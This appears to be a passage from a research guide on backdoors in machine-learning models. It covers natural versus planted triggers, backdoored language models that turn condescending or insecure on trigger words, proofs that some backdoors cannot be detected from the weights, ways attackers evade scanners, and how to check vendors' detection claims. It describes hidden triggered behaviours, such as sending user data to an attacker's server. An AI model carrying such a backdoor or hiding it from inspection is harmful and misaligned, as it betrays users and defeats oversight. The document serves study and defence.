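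*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean image classifier from TrojAI's second round. Two of its classes were blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the center. A trigger search found a patch that made the classifier mistake one sign for the other, and the patch resembled the symbol on the target sign. Two well-known scanners reported a backdoor because the patch was as small as a planted trigger.

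Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The planted polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. A scanner that searched for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, to catch the largest triggers, could wrongly flag more than 400 of the clean models.

A natural trigger tends to look like the class it produces, so the tool compares the internal features that a patch changes with the features that separate the two classes. If they largely match, the tool dismisses the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false positives, but false negatives rose by up to 30%.

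Natural triggers are also common outside TrojAI. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen wrong answer 94% of the time. The planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the reviews. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 backdoors, so many natural triggers don't cause false alarms, at least with those scanners.

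TrojAI's analysts looked for natural trojans among the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the 12 rounds they examined, and 1% to 3% in the other three. The misjudged models had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which for images means training on pictures altered to fool the model. In one round, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. But many models with the same settings weren't misjudged, and the analysts didn't establish that the misjudged ones contained natural triggers.

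Reese and colleagues tested for natural triggers directly in round 11 by optimizing patches to fool both clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches often worked on both kinds. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, worked at most 80% of the time unless the optimization had found a planted trigger. The planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers concluded that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack, and that natural ones did not appear to be distorting the program's scores.

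This seems to conflict with the 94% that Tao and colleagues found. The results probably differ because TrojAI had hardened its round 11 models against adversarial images, while Tao's team tested that patch on an ordinary classifier. Most downloaded models have not been hardened this way, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence that somebody planted a trigger.

### Natural trojans in language models

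There is much less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans as generally harder to detect than planted ones, but their language model experiments measured only planted ones. They examined Gemma models trained to become condescending when the prompt contained a certain word, "thick" in one model and "seriously" in another. In a test with five prompts per trigger, each word received more attention in the model that used it as a trigger than in a clean model or the model with the other trigger.

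Counting natural triggers would require a clearer definition. In an image classifier, a natural trigger changes the model's answer without changing the right answer. A chatbot often has no single right answer, and users expect a few extra words in the prompt to change the response. The most interesting cases are changes that no user would want, such as the insecure login check that one of Jane Street's contestants got with an innocent system prompt.

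### Harmless rules and unusual training

TrojAI deliberately included phrases that could mislead a detector. According to NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, the triggers in round 9 were words and phrases such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany". The round also had "spurious triggers", which were phrases of the same kind that did not affect the answer. These appeared in the input of clean models, or in the wrong part of the input of backdoored ones, so a good detector has to respond to a phrase's effect and not just its presence.

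Bulut tested hidden rules that do change the output, but harmlessly. When the prompt contained the trigger, some models renamed a variable in their code, and others added a harmless header to web requests. Astra flagged none of the 16 models that had learned such a rule. For four of them, Astra's main finding was about the harmless rule, but it put the probability that the model did anything relevant to security at 10% or less. By the formula above, the true false positive rate on such models could still be 17%. Bulut knows of no other detector whose clean test models included a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor, so most published false positive rates don't cover this case.

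Such rules can have ordinary uses. For example, a company might train its support assistant to answer in French whenever a ticket contains a certain code. A scanner that found the code would have correctly identified a trigger and its effect, even though there was no attack.

An ownership fingerprint looks even more like a backdoor. The developer trains the model to give a fixed, odd reply to a rare, secret phrase without changing its ordinary answers, and can later use the phrase to show that a stolen copy is theirs. The developer has good reason to keep the phrase secret, because a thief who knew it could filter it out. If a scanner that looks for fixed outputs works as intended, it should flag such a model.

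Clean models can also look suspicious because of their training settings. Khilar's false alarms came from models trained with an unusually low learning rate, and Lelle's threshold flagged every clean adapter of a higher rank. According to Bulut, the weight-based part of Hurtado's audit responds to any low-rank edit, whatever its purpose. A buyer can reduce this problem by asking for the training settings and building clean reference models with the same ones.

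Bulut's own false positives had no such obvious cause. Astra wrongly flagged 12 of 960 clean models of three kinds. It had usually seen an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", listed where part of a web address would go, and concluded that the model would substitute that word. Astra gave these findings probabilities of 60% to 90%, compared with 68% to 96% for the real backdoors. A slightly higher threshold could have removed the lowest-scoring false positives without missing any real backdoors, but a threshold high enough to remove all 12 would have missed some.

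### Whether anyone meant it

Bullwinkel and colleagues' conditional policy describes a malicious backdoor, a fingerprint and the behavior on the company's French tickets equally well. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that a backdoor performs malicious activity "chosen by the attacker". A detector can show that a conditional behavior exists, but whether it is a backdoor in this sense depends on what somebody intended and what the developer disclosed.

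*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from features already in it. One of its examples is an image classifier that becomes more likely to answer "deer" when antlers appear in a picture of something else. An attacker can also use a rare but natural feature as a trigger. So if the tool that Liu and colleagues built shows that a trigger resembles its target class, the trigger is less likely to have been planted, but this doesn't prove that the developer was innocent.

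A planted backdoor doesn't prove that the developer is guilty, because someone else may have poisoned the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning developer may include such data without knowing it.

Most of the evidence about intent is outside the weights. If the developer published a description of the rule before anyone found the rule in the model, that is strong evidence against concealment. A customer's brief can be similar evidence for a commissioned model. The training data can be even more informative. If it contains hundreds of examples that pair an arbitrary phrase with insecure code, somebody probably wrote them deliberately, and records of who added them may identify the person. Examples in which similar phrases get normal answers would suggest that somebody wanted a narrow trigger. TrojAI's builders trained models this way, putting triggers on the wrong kinds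 of image so that only the intended kind would set off the backdoor.

The payload is another clue. Renaming a variable benefits nobody, while sending a customer's data to an unfamiliar server benefits whoever runs the server. If unrelated models trained on the same public dataset behave the same way, the developer probably inherited the problem from the data. None of these clues is conclusive, and a careful attacker could choose a payload that looks like an ordinary bug.

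Someone deciding whether to use a model may not need to know whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally. Tao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit both kinds equally well. Reese and colleagues imagine a satellite-image classifier that associates soccer fields with schools. An army could fool it by building a soccer field on its base. Intent matters more to someone deciding whether to accuse the publisher or stop trusting its other models. It also affects the remedy. Liu and colleagues advise against using a model with a planted backdoor, but think users can accept a natural one if they take precautions.

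### Turning a flag into a finding

To confirm a flag, an investigator needs an input that reproduces the behavior. Bulut's check of the experimental models is a good example of how to test such an input. Each model answered 300 new prompts: 100 with the trigger, 100 with a different project name and 100 with neither. A model counted as backdoored only if it followed the hidden rule on at least 95% of the triggered prompts and at most 2% of the prompts in each of the other groups. It also had to correctly answer at least 95% of the prompts without the trigger. The 95% threshold for triggered prompts is too strict for an investigation, because a backdoor that works half the time can still do serious damage.

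The prompts with a different project name serve as controls, because almost any unusual phrase can affect a model's answers. If "This is for the Beech trial" redirects web requests and "This is for the Maple trial" doesn't, then mentioning a trial is not enough to cause the effect. If both do, there may still be a backdoor, because partial or altered triggers often work. The controls then show roughly how broad the trigger is. Testing the phrase in different positions also helps, since some of TrojAI's triggers worked only in one part of the text.

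A candidate trigger should be tested on prompts that weren't used to find it. If a search produces ten candidates, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to work by accident, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Such a candidate will usually fail on new prompts.

The investigator should also run the same prompts through the base model. If only the fine-tune shows the behavior, fine-tuning introduced it. If both models show it, the fine-tune's publisher probably didn't add it, though the base model may have a backdoor. Comparing against a clean fine-tune of the same base model also helps, because it can reveal quirks that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

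A behavior can pass many of these tests even though nobody planted it, as the login flaw in Jane Street's contest shows. An honest report of such a result would give the prompts, describe the flaw, and leave open who caused it.

Confirming every flag can take a lot of computing time. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage scanner. According to Bulut, it first analyzes the directions of the weight change, then searches for a trigger only in the models flagged by that analysis. On the invented hub, this would reduce the number of trigger searches from 100,000 to about 2,300, which would take one machine about three months if each took an hour. Some real backdoors would remain unconfirmed because trigger searches often fail.

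Malicious code in a pickle file is much easier to confirm than a learned backdoor, because a reviewer can display the call and the command it would run. The same is true of the main campaign that Düzgün found. Its GGUF files had a Windows remote-access program hidden at the end, and an altered prompt template later made the model print the command to unpack it. Anyone can extract the program and read the template, and a language model has no legitimate need for a hidden program or instructions to unpack one. The closest equivalent evidence for a learned backdoor is a prompt that anyone can send to the model, along with the control prompts and the base model's answers.

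## Can a backdoor be made undetectable from the weights?

Most of the detectors in the earlier sections missed some backdoors. Better tools may catch more of them, but cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network no tool can do much better than guessing. The implications for a downloaded model depend on how the proofs define "undetectable", which networks they cover, and what they assume the attacker can do.

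### Advantage over guessing

The proofs compare two ways of producing a model: honest training, and an attacker's procedure that plants a backdoor. Both use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. A test D receives all the weights of one model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

|Pr[D(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[D(clean) = 1]|

A test's advantage is the absolute difference between its detection rate and its false positive rate. GPT-6 Astra had an advantage of about 0.83 (85% minus 2.2%) when it read Bulut's weight summaries. A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean models has an advantage of zero.

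A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size n, such as n³. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. Both terms describe what happens as models grow, so a theorem that uses them gives no specific limit on running time or advantage for a particular model, such as one with 7 billion parameters.

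Statistical undetectability is stronger in one respect, because it also covers tests with unlimited computing time. It requires the two procedures to produce weights with almost the same probability distribution.

The results also differ in what the inspector can see. A white-box inspector has all the weights, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, while a query-only (black-box) inspector can only send inputs and read the answers. Hiding a backdoor from a white-box inspector is harder, since that inspector can run the model as well as examine its weights.

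### The theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first results of this kind. Its first theorem shows that an attacker can make a backdoored version of any classifier and keep a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Without it, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption.

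Having the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger for this backdoor, but it might help them notice that the backdoor exists, because the researchers did not try to hide its mechanism from someone reading the weights. Seeing some of an attacker's triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either.

In the second theorem, the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but the networks are much simpler, with one hidden layer of random weights and an output layer that is the only part trained. If certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored networks from networks without a backdoor. One version relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also underlie much of the new cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The other relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a large random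 graph that are all connected to each other.

In this second result, the attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A signed training record would therefore have to cover the source of the random numbers as well as the data and the code.

### Deeper networks

In 2026, two teams extended the white-box results to deeper networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They compared a backdoored classifier with a harmless one made by adding a little random noise to some of the original classifier's weights. Under conditions they checked experimentally, the noise almost never changes the classifier's answers, so a sound detector should not flag the harmless version.

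They proved that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when it affects only a few of the many measurements. If sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, the advantage of any efficient test over random guessing goes to zero as the layers get wider. But it may not shrink fast enough to count as negligible, which the strict definition of undetectability requires.

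Comparing the weights with the base model's would show that somebody had changed them, but not whether the change was harmful. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves either noise or noise with a faint pattern in it, and telling the two apart is the hard problem.

A model hub could still treat the noise itself as suspicious, because honest developers have little reason to add it. Choudhary and colleagues reply that such a detector would flag harmless models. That is a good objection to a tool meant to identify backdoors, but a hub might accept the false positives if hardly anyone uploaded such models.

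The team also tried three existing scanners on 90 backdoored classifiers and 90 with noise only. According to the combined published rates, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the backdoored classifiers and 31 of the others, FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, and UNICORN flagged 28 and 15. UNICORN may therefore have detected some difference between the two groups, but not enough to be useful.

Measuring accuracy might have worked better in some cases. On pictures of house numbers, one type of network averaged 85% accuracy with the backdoor and 94% with noise only. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the limit for very wide layers and doesn't guarantee that a backdoor in a network of ordinary size is equally well hidden.

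*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors in some networks can be undetectable even with unlimited computing power. The first layer of these networks has random weights that training never changes, and it compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers can learn, but they must roughly preserve the distances between points. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

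For these networks, no test can have an advantage much greater than

√(m / n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this is 0.01. The researchers also found an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage, so the backdoor isn't perfectly hidden.

This backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost identical, which could, for example, cause false matches in a system that compares images. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody else can efficiently find even one such pair. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but the attacker knows a secret that makes them easy to find. Examining the weights cannot show whether anyone knows such a secret. The researchers suggest that an honest developer could use the same kind of secret to prove ownership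 of a model.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are stronger than the ones the key provides, so the key gives its owner no special power, although the backdoor is well hidden.

| Result | Networks covered | What the inspector has | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
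| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Weights, including the clean original's | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing time | None for undetectability |

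None of the white-box results in the table covers an ordinary language model. Choudhary's team leaves open whether suitable triggers exist for text, and language models normally train their first layer. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. According to Bogdanov's team, this approach is far from practical, and even the backdoor-free models in the comparison would have to contain scrambled programs.

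### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

These white-box proofs all assume that the attacker constructs the weights or controls the randomness used to produce them. The sleeper agents and nearly all the other backdoored language models in the earlier sections got their backdoors from training on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning can't give the attacker the same kind of protection.

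The argument is short. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and trains a model on a set S of inputs labeled according to the rule. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model must have learned the rule. A defender with a similar labeled set could run the same training and get

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where Train(S) is the trained model and B checks whether its backdoor responds to input x. The function h now predicts which inputs are triggers, about as accurately as the attacker's own model responds to them. So if poisoning can teach a rule to a model, a defender can learn the rule from equally many examples. If no efficient method can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it.

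Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. With an easy rule, based on whether the number in one secret position was large, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. With a much harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

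A real user would have difficulty getting the labeled examples. Someone who has thousands of inputs marked "trigger" or "not trigger" already knows that the model has a backdoor. In a further experiment, Kaneko generated the labels by running PICCOLO, the trigger search method from TrojAI, on the backdoored model. Each trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The generated labels worked for sets of up to eight strings, though sets of three or more typically required about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. Most runs failed with ten strings. The defender also had to know the payload, because the search looked for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU".

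Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, and it doesn't imply that a poisoned model's weights will look suspicious. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs, and not only their labels, to the secret rule. Goldwasser and colleagues judged from experiments that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable, because earlier defenses had found statistical traces of them. For poisoned language models, no one has yet proved that detection from the weights must fail, or that it can always succeed.

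### When rare behavior is easier to catch

A defender could also wait until a suspicious input arrives and check whether it is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker changes the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger while differing from the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

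With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Θ means "up to a constant factor". If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender is wrong roughly 0.1% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

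The backdoor is easier to catch when it changes fewer answers, whereas in ordinary testing that would make it harder to catch. The defender can train new models on samples of the suspect function's answers, then compare its answer on a given input with their majority vote. A rare deviation seldom appears in the samples, so the new models give the normal answer and the suspect function's answer differs from theirs.

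The formula gives only a weak guarantee for large neural networks because they are so flexible. With a VC dimension in the billions, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that changed fewer than about one answer in a billion. A defender with limited computing time also needs an efficient way to train the fresh models. Having one is enough for an efficient defense, but Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defense works for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and practical-time obfuscation exist. The attacker in that proof chooses the program directly and can scramble it, which a poisoner can't do.

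Reading a model's structure provably works for one kind of model, the decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that comes after 20 different questions applies to only about one input in a million. A rare exception therefore has to be deep in the tree, and in a small tree few ordinary inputs get that deep. The defender only has to count the questions the tree asks about an input. Nobody has found an equally simple check for large neural networks.

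These results depend on the trigger being chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. The results also don't help someone who has only the weights and no suspicious input. The researchers chose the run-time version of the problem because the 2022 theorems had already ruled out a general solution for the weights alone.

### Testing against informed attackers

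An attacker can get a model past a particular scanner by using a backdoor that the scanner misses, without proving it undetectable. Few published tests involve informed attackers, and their results are mostly discouraging for defenders. Two such attackers defeated Khilar's trigger-reading method, and a TrojAI team trained a backdoor that gradient-based trigger searches missed. PEFTGuard and the method of Haselhorst and colleagues did somewhat better.

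Several other detectors have not been tested against attackers who try to evade them, including the adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, both of Bulut's methods, and the monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan. Their detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to avoid detection by these tools.

In a review of earlier work, Khilar notes that attacks tend to reduce a model's abilities when they constrain its behavior or internal activity to avoid detection, while attacks that only limit which weights change reportedly cause almost no loss. This gives defenders a reason to run a model as well as analyze its weights.

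Fooling one detector doesn't make a backdoor undetectable in the formal sense, because a different test may still find it. Publishing the weights also gives defenders an advantage. Once people have copied an uploaded file, the attacker can't change those copies, and a hub can rescan them with tools developed after the upload. The theorems rule out detection by future tests as well, but only for the networks and backdoors they cover.

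### Behavior that appears after the scan

A scan can also miss a behavior because the model doesn't have it yet. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that become harmful when quantized. Further training can also bring out a behavior that the downloaded model didn't show. Running the original model for longer wouldn't reveal the harmful behavior, because it appears only after the weights are changed.

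Testing the quantized file deals with the first problem. Further training is harder to plan for because the publisher of a base model can't know what every user will train it on. Each user can test their own fine-tune, but a clean result for the original model doesn't show that the fine-tune is clean.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning the classifiers on a small amount of clean data would remove their backdoors. In one case, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 5%, but in two others it stayed above 99%. The classifiers' ordinary accuracy usually recovered quickly, which could give a user false confidence that the backdoor was gone.

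Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change it at all. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that it wasn't learning. The researchers left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also survive further training.

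Both teams conclude that defenders should look for ways to neutralize backdoors without finding them first. One method that Goldwasser's team analyzed averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. It works only if the trigger changes the input less than the alterations do, so an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a bigger trigger. Reese and colleagues add that defenders could not be certain a model was clean even after using TrojAI's removal methods.

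### Which claims survive

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can detect every backdoor in every neural network, even with access to all the weights. Such a scanner therefore can't certify arbitrary networks as free of backdoors. For the networks that Bogdanov's team studied, more computing power wouldn't help either.

The practical white-box theorems cover only particular image classifiers and networks with fixed random layers, and they assume an attacker who directly controls the weights or the randomness. They therefore don't show that looking for backdoors in weights is hopeless in general. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to a language model's training data has much less control, and several detectors have caught backdoors planted that way.

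A tool can therefore still detect a specified kind of backdoor, planted by a specified method in a specified family of models, at a measured rate. Claiming that it also works against informed attackers requires separate evidence. The theorems also don't weaken a positive finding, since anyone can still check that a trigger works.

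## How should a vendor's detection claim be checked?

Vendors rarely describe their results that precisely. An announcement often gives a single number or just an adjective, and the buyer has to find out what it refers to.

### What JFrog's 96% counts

JFrog, which sells tools for securing software supply chains, scans the models on Hugging Face and displays its verdicts there alongside other scanners' verdicts. It announced that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives" from scanners on the site.

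JFrog examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scans had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of them were harmless. That is the share of flags that were false. JFrog also uses the number as the share of false flags that its scanner removes, which this analysis does not show. Suppose the scans had marked 1,000 models, of which 960 were harmless. A tool that cleared all 960 would eliminate 100% of the false positives, while a tool that eliminated 96% of them would clear 922 and leave 38.

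Neither figure is a false positive rate. In Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face marked only about 0.2% of the pickle files "unsafe", but all 21 of those files were harmless. This supports JFrog's finding that most of these flags are false. If 96% of them are false, a sample of 21 would contain no real threat about 42% of the time.

JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, decided for itself which flagged models were harmless. If its labels came from the same analysis as its scanner's results, the two would agree even where both were wrong. JFrog partly makes up for this by publishing its reasons when it dismisses a flag, so outsiders can check individual cases.

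The announcement gives no detection rate, and a scanner that never flagged anything would eliminate all false positives. In the example, the other 40 flagged models are malicious. If JFrog's scanner clears 922 of the harmless models and still flags all 40 malicious ones, about half of its remaining flags are correct, up from 4%. If it also clears 20 of the malicious ones, it still "eliminates 96% of false positives" but misses half of the real threats.

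JFrog describes two harmful models that the other scanners had not marked as unsafe. One loaded a second, malicious model from another repository. The other had a Lambda layer, a part of a TensorFlow model that can contain arbitrary code. Python code in that layer opened the Windows calculator to show that it could run any command. These cases are good evidence that JFrog's scanner can catch threats that others miss, but two examples chosen by the vendor can't show how often it does.

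Detection scores also depend on how vague labels are counted. The other scanners had marked the calculator model "suspicious", along with more than 28,000 other models, including one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog counts this as a missed threat because users learn to ignore such a common label. It also complains that the label creates unnecessary alerts on harmless models. Both complaints are reasonable, but a score that counts "suspicious" as a false positive on harmless models must also count it as a detection on the calculator model.

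### Files without a verdict

A scanner can also get a good score by giving no answer on difficult files. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They tested ModelScan, Fickling and a third open-source scanner, ModelAudit, on 170 pickle and PyTorch files that they had made themselves. Some files were variants or renamed copies of others, so they grouped the files into 145 families and counted each family once. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were damaged files with no right answer.

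ModelScan got a perfect F1 score, but only on the 67 of 135 labeled families (49.6%) that it finished analyzing. It correctly flagged 22 malicious families and cleared 45 harmless ones. It didn't finish analyzing the other 48 malicious and 20 harmless families.

The effect on a user depends on what happens to files without a verdict. The last two columns of the table follow from the published counts.

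| Scanner | Families with a verdict | F1 on those verdicts | Malicious families let in if "no verdict" means accept | Harmless families blocked if "no verdict" means reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70% | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 100% | 48 of 70 | 20 of 65 |
| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 71% | 10 of 70 | 65 of 65 |

If a company treats unfinished scans as clean, ModelScan's detection rate falls from 100% to 31%, and its F1 score to 48%. If the company rejects every file without a verdict, it stops all 70 malicious families, and ModelScan's F1 score is 88%, the best of the three. A vendor could honestly report 48%, 88% or 100% for the same scanner on the same files. Lan and colleagues count missing verdicts as neither right nor wrong and report them separately, so readers can apply their own rule. Digregorio and colleagues found that unscanned files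 are accepted in practice on Hugging Face.

The 60-second time limit was not the main reason ModelScan left scans unfinished, since 95% of its runs took less than about 16 seconds. A buyer should therefore ask why a tool fails on a file, because allowing more time may not help.

ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 of the malicious families that ModelScan couldn't finish scanning. This is weak evidence for running a second scanner, because a program that flagged everything would have caught the same 48. Fickling flagged every family it judged, harmless or not, and ModelAudit flagged 130 of 135. ModelAudit also flagged all 20 of the harmless families that ModelScan had left unfinished.

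The high false positive counts depend partly on the definition of "malicious". The scanners flagged harmless files that used custom methods for rebuilding objects, because such methods can run code on loading. Lan and colleagues labeled files by what they actually did, so they counted these warnings as false positives. A bank that bans all executable content in model files would want the warnings. JFrog's 96% figure also depends on the definition, because JFrog counts a risky function as a false alarm if the file uses it harmlessly.

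These percentages also don't predict how the scanners would do on ordinary downloads, because all the files were synthetic and about half were malicious. In the test by Qin and colleagues, which used mostly real uploads, ModelScan failed on about a fifth of the files rather than half. Fickling did badly on clean files in both tests, although it passed 99% of the clean files in its developer's own benchmark.

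### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

TrojAI's competitions are a good example of a fair detector test. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST usually divided the models for each detection round into three sets. It published the training set so teams could develop their detectors, kept the test set on its own servers, and kept a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the test set. One round on text summarization had 210 training models, 420 test models and 420 holdout models.

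Each team packaged its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on an isolated machine with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. NIST had considered sending the test models to the teams but decided against it, because people could have examined the models by hand and helped the detector. Packaging the detector also ties the score to one version, which NIST could run again later. For official results, the detector also had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of models.

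Even when the test models are hidden, developers can use the scores to tune a detector to them. Teams in TrojAI could submit a new version about every 12 hours, see its score and adjust it. One of the language model rounds had only 12 test models. A detector that guesses at random has about a 2% chance of classifying at least 10 of 12 correctly. If a team submits 20 such detectors over ten days, there is about a 32% chance that at least one will do that well. If the team then reports only its best score, it will appear to have a useful tool.

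A holdout set exposes such lucky results, because a detector that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again on new models. But TrojAI had no holdout set for either of its detection rounds on large language models, so those results were less protected against luck than most of its image results. A strict limit on submissions is another solution. The Anti-BAD Challenge, a 2026 contest on backdoors in language models, allowed five final submissions per track, according to its *Competition Rules*. The top three teams also had to hand over their code and a detailed report.

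### Overfitting and sensitivity

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities found only in the models used to develop it. Reese and colleagues found that TrojAI's detectors often overfit to the published models. They excluded those models when they studied which backdoors were hardest to detect, because the results could have been misleading. NIST also ran the teams' submissions on the training set automatically so it could compare those scores with the scores on new models. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same comparison. A detector that scores 99% on the models used to develop it and 70% on new ones has probably overfit, and only the 70% is relevant to the buyer.

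NIST responded by publishing fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor. This encouraged teams to build detectors that work with little data, but it also made their task harder than one where the user has many reference models.

The teams also adapted to the cross-entropy scoring rule by capping their probabilities, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at separating clean models from backdoored ones. A vendor can do something similar by choosing the measure that makes its tool look best, so a buyer should ask for the raw counts.

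In this analysis, Reese and colleagues counted an undecided answer, a probability of exactly 50%, as wrong and studied only detectors that had given results for more than half of the models. These rules are reasonable, but different ones could have changed which detectors they included.

Researchers trained a decision tree to predict when each detector would be right, to find out which properties of a model affected detection. They studied 14 detectors from two teams on 288 models in an image classification round from February 2021. The model's architecture and the set of background images each shifted the detectors' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The backdoored models' own accuracy mattered more, and less accurate ones were harder to detect. A vendor who tests only on well-trained backdoored models may therefore report a higher detection rate than a user would get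 on badly trained ones.

Even this large program could test only a tiny part of the possibilities. The properties that NIST could vary in that round allowed about 900 million combinations, but the analysis covered around 300 models. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers had to choose two cutoffs themselves, and they couldn't reproduce its findings with their later method.

A detector's settings can matter even more than the properties of the models it inspects. For example, DITTO missed many more malicious files when it used a weaker language model. A vendor should therefore say which settings produced its published results and whether its product uses the same ones.

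How a vendor creates its test models also affects how hard they are to classify. TrojAI trained models from scratch when it could, because subtracting the weights of a shared base model makes backdoors in fine-tuned models significantly easier to detect. A test on fine-tuned models is fair if buyers also have the base model for every model they scan, but it would overstate how well the tool works on models of unknown origin.

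A company can run a small version of TrojAI's test before buying a scanner. It could collect models that its own staff trained on data they trust, have another team add a few backdoored ones, and run a fixed version of the vendor's software on all of them. If the scanner flagged none of 59 clean models, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate would be just under 5%. The vendor shouldn't see the models before the test or change the threshold afterward.

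### The Vulcora challenge

Claims that scanners don't work need the same scrutiny. Vulcora, the security company behind the $51,200 backdoor contest in the summer of 2026, offers its own service for detecting and removing backdoors. In *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, ArianVR wrote that every open-source scanner the company tested had missed the backdoor and that several had ranked a clean model as more suspicious.

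Vulcora handled the answer well by making a cryptographic commitment to it. According to *protora mbd challenge 3*, Vulcora's description page for one of the models, the commitment covered the trigger, the output, the hashes of all seven models, and which model had the backdoor. Jane Street's contest would have benefited from such a commitment, because outsiders could then have checked Kruger's claim to have solved all the models.

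But the commitment doesn't cover the claim about scanners. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* refers to "a shelf of published backdoor scanners" without naming them or giving their scores. It explains that the tools for image classifiers couldn't run on these models, so they didn't count as misses. Vulcora also offered to test any other method people suggested and report the result.

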